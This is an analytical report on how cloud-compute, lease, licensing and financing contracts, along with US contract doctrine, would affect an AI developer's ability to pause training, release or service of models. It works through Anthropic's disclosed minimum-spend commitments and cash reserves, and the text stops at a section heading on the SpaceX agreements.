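# How commercial contracts affect an AI lab's ability to pause

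## What a pause is and how a contract bears on it

An AI developer signs contracts to rent the computers that train its models, to sell access to the finished models, and to raise money against its expected income. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, have each promised hundreds of billions of dollars to the firms that supply their computing power, and some of those agreements run into the 2030s. The agreements would still bind either company if it decided that its next model was too dangerous to build or its current one too dangerous to leave running.

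A pause is a developer's decision to stop training a more capable model, releasing a finished one, or serving a released one, either temporarily or indefinitely. The idea has some support inside the industry. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that in June 2026, days after filing confidentially to go public, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development, provided that its global peers agreed and someone could enforce the deal. Those conditions concern rivals and governments, but a lab's ability to pause would also depend on its suppliers, lenders and customers.

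### Three things a developer can stop

A training pause does not affect customers on the day it starts, because the existing models stay available. It does leave a large block of rented computing power idle, though the developer could use some of it to serve customers. As publicly described, the minimums in the big cloud agreements are based on dollars spent, whatever the spending is for. A lab with fast-growing sales might therefore absorb a training pause without paying for much idle hardware, but a lab with flat sales could not.

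In a release pause, the developer has already paid to train the model but keeps it in-house. Ordinary customers have little to complain about, since they generally buy access to the models on offer and have no promise about the next one. Investors and partners may have such a promise. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that part of the further financing Google has agreed to provide to Anthropic depends on revenue targets. A model kept in-house brings in no sales, so a pause could make such targets harder to meet. A partner with a licence to a lab's models might also claim the new one.

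A service pause can be small or total. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), an early framework for responding to incidents with advanced models, describes a range of measures. At the mild end, a developer blocks particular users, caps the number of requests, or removes a feature such as fine-tuning (further training of a model for a customer's own task). At the severe end, it pulls the model from the market, cuts power to the machines that host it, destroys it, or bars its return until an independent reviewer approves. The precedents available in 2023 caused little disruption because Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before anyone had built much on either. *Deployment Corrections* predicted that withdrawal would get harder as customers came to depend on models, because a shutdown would break their applications and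 send them to competitors.

The table shows how the main kinds of contract bear on these decisions. Its entries are inferences from how such contracts are usually written, and individual contracts vary.

| Contract | Training pause | Release pause | Service pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud capacity with a minimum spend | Payments continue; capacity may sit idle | Payments continue; sales to cover them grow more slowly | Payments continue while sales fall |
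| Chip leases and loans | Rent and interest continue | Same, with less new income | Same, with a higher risk of default |
| Investment that depends on targets | Capacity milestones may slip | Revenue targets may slip | Revenue targets may slip badly |
| Licence to a partner | No new model to hand over | Dispute over whether the partner may have the finished model | Partner may go on running its own copy |
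| Customer contracts | Little effect | Little effect unless the lab promised the model | Refunds, credits or claims for non-delivery |

### The clauses that decide the cost

A minimum-spend commitment, also called take-or-pay, is a promise to pay at least a fixed sum for computing capacity, whether or not the buyer uses it. If a lab promises $100 a year and uses only $60 worth of computing, it still pays the full $100. The law firm Mayer Brown lists such terms, along with multi-year commitments and prepayments, as common features of these deals in *Portability of AI Compute Infrastructure in AI Acquisitions* (2026). Anthropic's agreements with Google, Amazon and Microsoft all contain minimums that apply "regardless of actual usage", according to its S-1, the registration statement a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before selling shares to the public.

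A party's rights to end a contract matter as much as what it owes under it. Termination for convenience is a right to end the contract without giving a reason, usually after a notice period. Termination for cause is a right to end it only if the other side has seriously breached it and not fixed the breach. Zinner reports that Anthropic can end its three big cloud agreements only for cause, apart from a right to cancel Microsoft capacity that never arrives. Its agreements with SpaceXAI allow either company to leave on 90 days' notice after an initial period. A lab that can leave for convenience can calculate the cost of a pause in advance, as the rent for the notice period. A lab that can leave only for cause has no such figure, because its own decision to pause is not a breach by the supplier.

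Exclusivity is a promise to buy from, sell through or license to only one party. It makes a pause harder on both sides. A distributor that may sell only one lab's models has nothing to offer when the lab withdraws them, and a lab that may use only one supplier cannot move its remaining work to a cheaper one.

A force majeure clause excuses performance when listed events outside a party's control, such as war or flood, prevent it. A change-in-law clause adjusts or ends duties when a new law or government order affects performance. Neither fits a voluntary pause, because both respond to things that happen to a party and a voluntary pause is the lab's own choice. Lawyers for cloud customers also try to keep the supplier's excuses narrow. Morgan Lewis, in *Navigating Cloud Computing Contracts*, tells customers to confirm that foreseeable shortages do not count as force majeure. A lab that bargains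 this way should expect the supplier to insist on equally narrow excuses for the lab. A safety carve-out would fit a voluntary pause, because it lets a party suspend, delay or refuse performance on stated safety grounds without being in breach.

### What a court does to a party that stops

Contract law in the United States is mostly state law, developed through court decisions. The Restatement (Second) of Contracts, which the American Law Institute published in 1981, summarises those decisions; courts often follow it but need not. The Uniform Commercial Code (UCC) is a model statute that nearly all states have enacted with variations, and its Article 2 covers sales of goods.

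Section 345 of the Restatement, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Breach*, lists the remedies a court can give the injured party, including money and an order that the other party perform, known as specific performance. Money is the normal remedy. Under section 359, a court does not order performance if damages would be adequate, and under section 366 it can decline to do so if supervision would be too great a burden. A judge who ordered a lab to train a model would have to decide how large and how good the model must be, and how soon the lab must train it. A cloud supplier does not need such an order, because it wants to be paid its rent.

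Damages for breach of contract compensate for the actual loss and do not punish. A central point of law professor Jason Scott Johnston's *An Economic Perspective on Contractual Excuse* (2025) is that a party may break its contract if it pays for the harm it does. So a lab can nearly always pause legally, but it has to be able to afford the damages.

A partner with a right to receive a finished model has a stronger case for a court order than a cloud supplier does. Handing over a copy is a single act that a judge can easily check, and a leading model may have no close substitute on the market. Courts do order performance in such circumstances. This is an inference from general doctrine, not from any ruling about an AI model, but it suggests that a court order is most plausible when a lab pauses a release.

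To owe nothing, a lab needs a legal excuse, and the obvious candidate is impracticability. Under section 261 of the Restatement, a party's duty ends if an event makes performance impracticable without that party's fault, and if both sides had assumed, as a basis of the contract, that the event would not happen. A voluntary pause fits each of these conditions badly. The event is the lab's own decision, and the lab owes its suppliers money, which it can pay as easily after the decision as before, at least until its income runs out.

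New York courts are stricter still. Johnston cites a study of almost 3,000 contracts from 2002 in which about half of those that chose a governing law, excluding mergers, chose New York's. The leading New York case, *Kel Kim v. Central Markets* (1987), concerned a roller-skating rink that had promised its landlord $1 million of liability insurance but could not buy more than $500,000 during an insurance crisis. The court refused to excuse the rink because performance had to be objectively impossible, through an event that nobody could have foreseen or guarded against in the contract. Johnston found 195 later New York cases that cite or discuss *Kel Kim*. Courts excused a party in only one of them, where performance would have violated a court order.

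Foreseeability would be a particular problem for an AI developer. In a 2014 case, a boxing promoter failed to produce a fighter who had tested positive for drugs, and the court held the promoter to the contract because the boxer had failed tests before. Anthropic warns in its S-1 that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). After such a warning, a company could hardly argue in court that a dangerous model was unforeseeable, since it could have asked for a clause covering that risk.

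According to Johnston, David Hoffman and Cathy Hwang argued during the COVID-19 pandemic that judges should refuse to enforce contracts whose performance would harm outsiders, and should rewrite them. Of the available theories, this one is the most favourable to a lab that stops for safety reasons. Johnston objects that judges have no objective standard for such harm, and that parties could no longer rely on their bargains. He is an advocate for narrow excuses, and reported cases leave out the disputes that parties settle, but courts did almost always enforce contracts during the pandemic, which supports his position. Even Hoffman and Hwang's theory would help a lab only in part, because paying for an idle data centre does not harm outsiders, though training a dangerous model may.

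### When a government gives the order

A party has a better legal excuse for stopping when a government has ordered it to. Section 264 of the Restatement, which the law firm Reed Smith (2020) discusses in a bulletin on the pandemic, treats a domestic or foreign government order as an event that both sides had assumed would not happen. The party therefore does not have to prove that assumption, as section 261 would otherwise require. It must still show that the order made performance impracticable and that it was not at fault. A lab that had lobbied for the order might face an argument that it was at fault.

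Section 2-615 of the UCC contains a similar rule for sellers of goods. Under New York's version (New York State Senate, *Excuse by Failure of Presupposed Conditions*, 2014), a seller that complies in good faith with a government order is not in breach for failing to deliver, even if the order later turns out to be invalid. The seller must notify its buyers promptly and, if it can still deliver part of what it promised, divide that part fairly among them. Access to a model over the internet is probably a service rather than a good, so a court would at most apply the section by analogy. That would help a lab in disputes with its customers but do little in disputes with its suppliers, where the lab is the buyer.

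*Lloyd v. Murphy*, a 1944 California case, shows the limit of the protection. A Los Angeles dealer had leased premises to sell new cars when the US government banned their sale as part of wartime rationing. The dealer asked to be released from the lease. The court refused because the landlord had offered to let the dealer sublet the site or use it for other business, so the lease still had value. By the same reasoning, a government order against training would excuse a lab from training but not from paying rent on its chips, since the chips could still serve existing models.

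Contracts often settle in advance which obligations a shutdown excuses. Johnston recounts that a New York climbing gym that closed under the pandemic lockdowns argued that its force majeure clause covered government restrictions. It did, but only for obligations "other than the payment of" rent, so the gym still had to pay. A temporary order also tends to give only temporary relief. *Reemergence of the Doctrine of Temporary Impracticality or Frustration Under Section 269* (2020), by the law firm Seyfarth, discusses the section of the Restatement under which a temporary obstacle normally suspends a duty rather than ending it.

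### Why the minimum is usually a price

US courts have almost always upheld take-or-pay clauses, even though a bill for unused computing can look like a penalty. Courts refuse to enforce penalties, meaning sums that a contract makes payable on breach and that bear no reasonable relation to the loss. But under a take-or-pay clause, they reason, the buyer has promised either to take the product or to pay for it. A buyer that pays without taking the product has therefore not breached the contract, so the rule against penalties does not apply.

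The reasoning comes mostly from natural gas, where the seller bears the risk of production and the buyer bears the risk that demand will fall. A federal court in Mississippi explored its limits in *Superfos Investments Ltd. v. Firstmiss Fertilizer, Inc* (1993). FirstMiss had agreed to buy at least 80,000 tons of ammonia a year but took only 62,856 tons in 1989, and Superfos billed it about $1.5 million for the difference. The court sided with FirstMiss. The contract gave FirstMiss no right to collect in a later year ammonia it had paid for but not taken. It also excused Superfos if its own supplier failed to deliver, so Superfos was not bearing the seller's usual risk. The court concluded that paying without receiving any ammonia in return was not a real choice, and that the clause was not a genuine take-or-pay clause.

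A paused lab probably could not use this argument with much success. Anthropic's right to cancel undelivered Microsoft capacity suggests that the supplier does bear a production risk. It is harder to tell whether Anthropic can carry unused spending forward. Zinner notes that the Google and Amazon minimums are subject to "certain adjustments and exceptions", but gives no further detail.

There is also a direct argument for treating the minimum as a price. *Cleaning Up Lake River* argues that a court misread the deal when, in a well-known case, it struck down a minimum-quantity clause as a penalty. Setting capacity aside cost the seller money and was valuable to the buyer, and the minimum was the price of that service. A reserved data centre fits this description rather well.

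How much a lab owes can depend on whether a shortfall payment is a price or damages. Suppose the supplier of the lab with the $40 shortfall rents the idle machines to someone else for $30. If the $40 is a price, the lab owes all of it unless its contract credits it for the new rental. If the lab has instead broken the contract and owes damages, the supplier has lost only $10. *Cleaning Up Lake River* raises the question of whether a seller's ability to find another customer should reduce its claim when a buyer leaves a take-or-pay contract early. When AI chips are scarce, as they were in 2026, the difference could be very large.

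It would also shape the negotiations that settle most disputes of this kind. Google, Amazon and Microsoft sell capacity to Anthropic and also own shares in it, so they would have some reason not to bankrupt it, though they would still begin with a strong legal claim.

### What a company's mission can and cannot do

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance the financial interests of stockholders, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a stated purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. If a stockholder sues over a pause, the directors can answer that the law required them to weigh more than the share price.

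A cloud supplier sues under its contract, not as a stockholder, and the public benefit form does not reduce what the company owes under that contract. The form does give directors more freedom to decide that a pause is worth the cost.

### Four effects on a pause

Contracts most often affect a pause by making it expensive. Minimum payments do this directly. Lost income does too, and faster in a business like Anthropic's. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that many of the company's customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. A service pause would stop the income immediately, but the lab would still have to pay its bills.

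A contract can also forbid a pause without using the word, for example by requiring the lab to keep a service running or to hand over each new model. The usual remedy for breach is money, so under most such contracts the lab could still pause but would owe damages. The exceptions are contracts that a court would enforce by ordering the lab to perform, and contracts with a government that can use powers no private customer has.

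Some contracts give a partner a licence and its own copy of a model, so the partner can keep running the model after the developer pauses. OpenAI's licence to Microsoft is the main case to examine. Such contracts undermine the purpose of the pause rather than the lab's finances, so money does not fix the problem. A milder version arises whenever a lab gives up computing capacity, because the supplier can rent the same chips to a competitor that has not paused.

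Finally, a contract can force a halt the lab did not choose. A supplier may end the contract after giving notice, or a lender may seize chips after a default. Such a halt depends on the supplier's or lender's commercial position, and it can take away the computers that run safety tests along with those that train the next model. The 90-day exit clause in the SpaceXAI agreements makes a voluntary pause cheaper for Anthropic, but it also lets SpaceXAI impose one.

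### What the filings show and hide

Most of what outsiders know about these terms comes from securities filings, and companies are legally liable for false statements in them. Anthropic filed its S-1 on October 26, 2026 with 33 exhibits, many of them contracts. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists a credit agreement, a chip lease, governance documents, and financing agreements with Amazon, Google and the chip company Broadcom. The list does not include the main cloud agreements with Google, Amazon and Microsoft. For those, readers depend on Anthropic's summary, and a summary of a termination right leaves out the definitions and exceptions that lawyers would argue over.

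Even the published contracts are incomplete. Item 601(b)(10)(iv) of Regulation S-K, part of the SEC's disclosure rules, lets a company redact information that is not material and that it treats as private or confidential. Anthropic redacted chip prices, the revenue targets tied to Google's funding and the capacity milestones tied to Amazon's, among other things. Outsiders can therefore see that a pause might cost Anthropic some of its funding, but not how long the pause would have to last to do so.

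The numbers also need to be read with care. Anthropic left the totals in its table of commitments blank in October and supplied them in an amendment of November 10, which put purchase and lease obligations at $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Such a total can include both sums that are due whatever happens and sums that a party could avoid by giving notice. Mayer Brown warns that capacity reservations and leases that have not yet begun may not appear in standard financial statements. One press report put Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud at $200 billion over five years, while the S-1 gives a minimum of about $114.5 billion over seven, and Zinner could not establish whether the two figures cover the same agreements.

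OpenAI's terms are harder to piece together because much of the public record consists of filings by listed companies it has deals with, such as Microsoft and the cloud company CoreWeave, and those companies disclose what matters to their own shareholders.

The same test of relevance applies to safety terms. In securities law, "material" means important to a reasonable investor. A clause that let a lab suspend a training run for a month on safety grounds might matter a great deal to the public but barely affect the value of the shares, in which case the company could lawfully redact it. The absence of such a clause from the published documents is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

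## Anthropic's minimum-spend agreements with Google, Amazon and Microsoft

Anthropic has committed to pay its three main cloud suppliers at least $276.2 billion over roughly the next decade, whether or not it uses the computing capacity. The figure comes from the company's amended registration statement (S-1/A), filed on November 2, 2026, a week after the original. The table follows Sean's (2026) summary in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. The table's yearly averages assume even spending, which is unlikely because the suppliers are still building much of the capacity.

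| | Google | Amazon | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | March 2026, amended through October | April 2026 | November 2025 |
| Term | April 2026 to July 2033 | May 2026 to April 2036 | November 2026 to mid-2033 |
| Minimum spend | $121.3 billion | $110.0 billion | $44.9 billion |
| Average per year | $16.5 billion | $11.0 billion | $6.7 billion |
| If Anthropic spends less | It pays the difference | It pays the difference | The minimum is still due |
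| How Anthropic can leave | Uncured material breach by Google | Uncured material breach by Amazon | Uncured material breach by Microsoft; it can also cancel blocks of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |

An exit for uncured material breach is a termination for cause, so Anthropic's own decision to pause does not open it.

Anthropic's minimum spend with Google rose from about $114.5 billion in the October filing to $121.3 billion a week later, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Public descriptions of the Amazon deal show how it divides risk, because they give a minimum for what Anthropic pays and a maximum for the computing power it receives. In April, Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) described the deal as more than $100 billion for "up to" 5 gigawatts. The S-1/A gives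 the amount as "at least" $110.0 billion.

Microsoft's agreement is the only one of the three with a partial exit. That exit may have some practical value because, according to Sean, Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the chip capacity it rents from other companies was arriving later than planned. If the delays reach Anthropic's blocks of capacity, Anthropic could cancel those blocks and owe less. But the right to cancel probably arises only when Microsoft misses a delivery date. A lab that wanted to pause in 2026 could not use it to drop the whole contract at once, because capacity promised for 2028 would not yet be late.

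The cost of a pause also depends on how often Google and Amazon compare Anthropic's spending with the minimum, which the press summaries do not include. Suppose Anthropic used no Amazon capacity for one year of the ten. If Amazon checks only at the end of the term, Anthropic could make up the gap by spending about $12.2 billion a year in the other nine years, and the pause would cost it nothing extra under this contract. If Amazon checks every year against an even schedule, Anthropic would owe $11.0 billion for capacity it did not use. The calculations below assume the harsher case, in which every payment is due on schedule.

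### The total and its conditional part

The three agreements make up about 31% of the $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations that Anthropic reported on November 10. The rest includes chip leases arranged with Broadcom, deals with smaller cloud companies such as Lambda and Nscale, and capacity from SpaceXAI under a contract that either side can end on notice. Anthropic has also agreed to take more capacity on TPUs, Google's AI chips, between 2028 and 2031. It estimates that this will cost $125 billion to $150 billion but leaves the amount out of its table of obligations, so some or all of it may be in addition to the $900.9 billion.

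Anthropic may not have to pay all of this money. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes the November 2 filing, when the total was $895.4 billion. About $213.8 billion of that was "subject to either exercisable termination rights or contingent conditions prior to commencement". The remaining amount, roughly $680 billion or three quarters of the total, was subject to neither. The total rose by only $5.5 billion in the next amendment, so the proportions have probably changed little.

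The $213.8 billion is less helpful to a lab that wants to pause than it looks, because most of the conditions that Cape Fear Advisors list concern whether the supplier can find financing, a building or regulatory approval. For example, $34.9 billion of the Lambda commitment ends if Lambda does not secure the lease on its facility, and Nscale has promised its best efforts to obtain financing. A decision to stop training would not entitle Anthropic to invoke any of these conditions.

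A pause might still indirectly cause some of these commitments to lapse. Suppliers of this kind borrow against their contracts, and a lender would hesitate to finance a data centre whose main tenant had just announced a pause. If the financing failed, the commitment would lapse. That would cut Anthropic's bills in later years but also leave it without capacity it might want when it resumed.

It would have almost no effect in the first year, when only about $4.3 billion of the conditional money is due. That is less than the cost of two months of SpaceXAI capacity at full delivery, which suggests that the $213.8 billion excludes most of the SpaceXAI spending. If so, Anthropic would save additional money by using its right to leave SpaceXAI.

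### A full stop with no revenue

A pause would be most expensive if Anthropic stopped training and also withdrew every model from sale. No one has reported such a plan, but this case gives a lower limit on how long Anthropic's money would last during a pause.

On September 30, 2026, Anthropic held $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments, a total of $131.9 billion. According to EconoTimes, $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments was due in the following twelve months, and the company would incur $451.6 billion before December 31, 2030.

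The $451.6 billion due by the end of 2030 should include the $70.7 billion due by September 2027. In the filing, substantially all of the remaining commitments fall between 2031 and 2045, which supports this reading. Subtracting the smaller amount leaves $380.9 billion for the 39 months from October 2027 to December 2030, or about $9.8 billion a month.

After paying the first year's bills, Anthropic would have $61.2 billion left. At $9.8 billion a month, that would last a little over six more months, so the money would run out after about 18 months, in April 2028. If the two figures did not overlap, the money would still last about 17 months.

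Spreading the payments evenly after the first year is a simplification. Cape Fear Advisors' figures for one part of the commitments rise from $29.2 billion in 2027 to $44.4 billion in 2028. If all the payments rose in a straight line but added up to the same totals, the early ones would be smaller and the money would last about 20 months.

The 18-month figure is already out of date, because Anthropic has since sold shares. Anthropic (2026) reported that it received gross proceeds of about $91.6 billion from its initial public offering (IPO), which closed on November 20. It raised a further $26.0 billion by selling non-voting shares privately to seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Broadcom. Together, the two sales add $117.6 billion before fees, bringing the total to about $249.5 billion. On the same assumptions, the money would now last about 30 months from October 2026, until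 the spring of 2029, or about 33 months if payments rise steadily.

These estimates leave out several large items, and the items do not all point the same way.

Salaries and other running costs would make the money run out sooner. In the third quarter Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $0.57 billion, so its total costs were about $17.5 billion. Of that, $9.9 billion was for compute and infrastructure and $2.0 billion was a non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. The remaining $5.7 billion or so comes to about $23 billion a year. Some of it is probably share-based pay, which uses no cash, and some would shrink if Anthropic had nothing to sell. If all these costs continued and were paid in cash, the post-IPO money would last about 25 months rather than 30.

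Anthropic's debt is a smaller problem. *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that it is $6.2 billion, the same amount as the older, interest-free loans that Amazon holds. Zinner explains that Amazon can choose to collect on these loans by reducing what it owes Anthropic under their commercial agreements. If Anthropic withdrew its models, Amazon would soon owe it much less and would have more reason to ask for cash.

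Unused credit and conditional funding would lengthen the period. Anthropic had $14.8 billion of unused credit at the end of September, and Google and Amazon have agreed to provide more money if certain conditions are met. Google's line was up to $20 billion, available until December 2030, but it shrinks by up to $10 billion if Google uses its option to buy shares alongside the IPO. The line's revenue targets cover the previous twelve months, so Anthropic might still meet one in the first months after it stopped selling and then miss every later one. Amazon will provide a further $15 billion in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. A lab planning a long halt would benefit from drawing what it could beforehand, but lenders who expected the halt would try to prevent that.

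The conditional commitments are the largest unknown. In the most favourable case, all $213.8 billion would have been due before 2031, but the conditions are not met and Anthropic owes none of it. Its bills up to the end of 2030 would then total about $238 billion, slightly less than its money after the IPO. The real total is almost certainly higher, because many of those agreements probably run past 2030 and some of the conditions will be met.

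The directors also could not spend down to the last dollar, because suppliers and lenders would see the same figures and press for new terms long before the money was gone. It seems that Anthropic could afford a complete stop of several months and still have the means to resume, while a stop of two years would probably end in a restructuring. Just before trading began, Ortutay similarly judged that Anthropic had ample cash but would go through it quickly if it could not raise more.

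### A training pause while sales continue

If Anthropic stopped only its training runs and sales continued at the third-quarter rate of $16.96 billion, it would take in about $67.8 billion a year. Its computing commitments due in the first twelve months are $70.7 billion, so sales would cover nearly all of them, and Anthropic would pay the rest and its other running costs from reserves.

The gap widens from October 2027, after which the commitments average about $117 billion a year and running costs bring the total to about $140 billion. If sales stayed flat, they would cover less than half of that total. The table compares the cases, counting months from October 2026 and assuming even payments after the first year.

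| Case | September money only ($131.9 billion) | With the November share sales ($249.5 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| No revenue, commitments only | 18 months | 30 months |
| No revenue, running costs unchanged | 15 months | 25 months |
| Sales drop by half at once, running costs unchanged | 20 months | 34 months |
| Sales steady at the third-quarter rate, running costs unchanged | 30 months | 49 months |

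On these figures, Anthropic could stop training more capable models for about four years before it ran out of money, if its customers stayed. That is much longer than most proposals for a safety pause would need. The IPO added about 19 months to the time Anthropic could pause.

The weak assumption is that sales hold steady. Customers buy from whichever lab has the best model for the price, and most of Anthropic's customers are free to leave. Kahn reports that in June Anthropic had only about $10.8 billion in contracted revenue it had not yet earned, which is less than one quarter's sales. Growth also seems to slow quickly when its models compare poorly with a rival's. Third-quarter revenue grew by about 47% over the previous quarter, which was slow by Anthropic's standards. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes the slowdown largely to a period when Anthropic's models compared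 poorly with OpenAI's in practical quality. Anthropic was still training and releasing models throughout. If it had stopped while OpenAI and Google went on, its sales would probably have started to fall within a few quarters, and the row for halved sales would be the better guide.

If a pause bound every leading lab, no competitor would offer a newer model, so it would be much safer to assume steady sales. The same contracts would therefore cost far less in a coordinated pause than in a unilateral one.

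### How research and customers share the machines

A training pause frees only the chips that Anthropic was using for training. The company runs research and customer requests on a shared pool of rented chips. A training run uses thousands of chips together on one job for weeks or months, while serving customers means answering a very large number of small requests whose volume changes through the day.

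Press accounts of the split are inconsistent. Kahn gives $2.4 billion for serving customers in the first half of 2026 and $9.7 billion for the computing and infrastructure behind research and development, a total of $12.1 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) cites the filing for a total of $8.945 billion across all uses in the same six months. The lower total is more credible because it matches Zinner's statement that these costs were 55% of revenue. Kahn's $9.7 billion may be the whole research budget, including salaries.

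If the $2.4 billion figure is right and covers only computing, customers accounted for about 27% of the total. The other 73%, or about $6.5 billion, presumably went mostly to research, but it would also include the company's own use of its models.

The idle capacity in a pause can be estimated without knowing how Anthropic divides its compute between training and serving customers. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, or about $39 billion a year, and has $70.7 billion of commitments due in the next twelve months. If sales stayed flat, about $31 billion of new capacity would go unused even if all the machines it ran in the third quarter had been serving customers. If only 27% of that compute had been serving customers, about $60 billion of capacity would go unused. Both estimates are rough, since some payments may cover buildings or capacity that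 arrives later. They still show that the idle machines would be mainly those Anthropic had ordered for growth, not just those that had been training its latest model.

### What to do with idle capacity

Anthropic is better placed than most buyers to move work between different suppliers' chips. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, describes software that assigns each job to a suitable chip among those its suppliers provide, including Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs and chips from Nvidia and AMD. Anthropic took years to build it. With such a system, a lab can switch a block of training machines to serving customers without rewriting everything that runs on them, although a cluster built for training may not be the cheapest place to answer requests.

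The obvious use for reserved machines freed by a training pause is serving paying customers. Anthropic was short of capacity in the third quarter and spent $5.0 billion on short-term rentals, which cost significantly more than capacity under its multi-year agreements. It could serve that demand from the freed machines and let the rentals expire, which would save up to $20 billion a year at the third-quarter rate. Part of that saving would come anyway, because Anthropic already plans to replace short-term capacity with cheaper long-term capacity.

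Customers could absorb only a limited amount of spare capacity. On Kahn's figures, each dollar spent on serving customers supported nearly seven dollars of sales in the first half of the year. At those prices, filling even $31 billion of spare capacity would require over $200 billion in sales. Anthropic could fill more of it by cutting prices or raising usage limits, but it would earn much less per machine.

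Safety research could use some of the remaining computing, which would still count towards the minimums. Researchers could test existing models for dangerous behaviour, study how they work internally, or repeat experiments at a scale they could not normally afford. None of this would bring in money, but Anthropic would owe the minimums anyway, so the extra cost would be small.

Two things would limit the use of idle capacity for safety research. Human researchers can design only so many experiments, and tens of billions of dollars is a very large budget for such a small field. AI agents could use far more of the capacity, but their safety work would be harder to distinguish from the work being paused. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as saying that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI. Thousands of agents running experiments on how models learn might produce the advances that the pause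 was meant to delay. A developer that planned to use idle capacity this way would need to say beforehand which experiments were allowed.

Reselling capacity would recover money directly, but cloud contracts often forbid it, and outsiders cannot check whether Anthropic's unpublished agreements allow it. A supplier could still agree to take machines back in return for a lower minimum. Prices in the autumn of 2026 would have helped Anthropic negotiate this, because a supplier could have rented the returned machines to someone else at a profit if short-term capacity cost significantly more than long-term capacity.

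A pause might eliminate that advantage, because tens of billions of dollars of capacity arriving on the market at once would push prices down. Investors were already nervous. EconoTimes cites a Reuters report that shares in CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN, which rent out AI computers, fell more than 30% in October as investors compared spending on AI infrastructure with revenue.

Reselling compute could also help a competitor that has not paused. The most likely buyers are the suppliers, and Anthropic warns in its S-1 that they compete with it and could "prioritize their own compute needs". Google, for example, trains leading models on the same TPUs that it rents to Anthropic. A lab that paused because it feared what the next generation of models could do might find it worth paying to keep the machines idle.

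### Why the commitments depend on growth

Anthropic acknowledges, in a passage that Kahn quotes, that "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to generate the cash for its commitments under these agreements. It also expects its growth rate to decline over time.

To pay an average of $117 billion a year from October 2027, Anthropic would need sales about 70% above the third-quarter rate. It would need to double its third-quarter sales to cover its running costs as well. That target is not unrealistic, given that quarterly revenue was $1.4 billion a year earlier. Cape Fear Advisors outlines two scenarios for the four quarters after September 2026, with revenue of $81.7 billion if growth keeps slowing and $193.6 billion if it continues at the third quarter's pace. Revenue in the faster scenario would comfortably exceed Anthropic's bills, but in the slower one it would only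 just cover the first year's commitments and would be well below what Anthropic owes in later years.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company plans capacity around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects, according to EconoTimes. If the plan works as he described, Anthropic could survive a training pause that hurt sales no more than a bad year would. But he said this before the company signed its current agreements with Google and Amazon. He was also describing weak demand, during which a lab can keep training and hope to win customers back. A lab that voluntarily pauses training can't try to win them back that way until the pause ends.

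The commitments average $5.9 billion a month in the year to September 2027 and $9.8 billion a month afterwards, so a later pause would expose Anthropic to a larger monthly bill. The company can only count on affording that bill if its revenue has grown by then, and it expects to need better models, and therefore more training, to get that revenue. Mowshowitz concludes from the S-1 that Anthropic will slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. The contracts do not prove him right, since the company now has enough money to stop training for a year or more, but because of them a pause would use up money it had raised to pay for growth.

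## Anthropic's SpaceX agreements, which either side can end

Either Anthropic or SpaceX can end their agreements without giving a reason, whereas Anthropic cannot leave its agreements with Google, Amazon and Microsoft this way. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, acquired his AI company xAI in February 2026. It now rents out part of the capacity of Colossus and Colossus II, two data centres in Memphis, Tennessee, where xAI trained its chatbot Grok. SpaceX still develops models that compete with Anthropic's.

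### How the terms grew

Anthropic and SpaceX signed their first agreements in May 2026. According to the S-1 that SpaceX filed that month, which the programmer Willison (2026) quotes, Anthropic was to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, and either party could terminate on 90 days' notice. Musk, however, called the deal "a 180 day lease" and wrote that SpaceX had asked for the short term, in a post quoted in Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Is Already Preparing to Evict Anthropic From SpaceX's Data Center*. Under the terms in the final prospectus, published in June, either party could give notice only after the first three months. Three months plus 90 days is about 180 days, so Musk may have been describing the earliest possible exit.

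Anthropic then ordered much more. Reuters saw a draft of its prospectus in September that put the agreements' maximum value at $84.5 billion, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除*, 2026). By the October filing, the maximum had risen to $120.5 billion. The table uses the comparison in *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

| | SpaceX's prospectus, June 2026 | Anthropic's S-1, October 2026 |
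|---|---|---|
| Monthly fee at full delivery | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion, expected from December 2026 |
| Total | $43.75 billion to $46.25 billion | Up to $120.5 billion |
| End of term | May 2029 | 2029, month not stated |
| Period without an exit | First three months | Until January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other |
| Notice after that | 90 days, by either party | 90 days, by either party |

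The exit clause is a standard SpaceX term and is not specifically related to safety. Google and the start-up Reflection AI have similar clauses, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026).

### What the right to leave is worth

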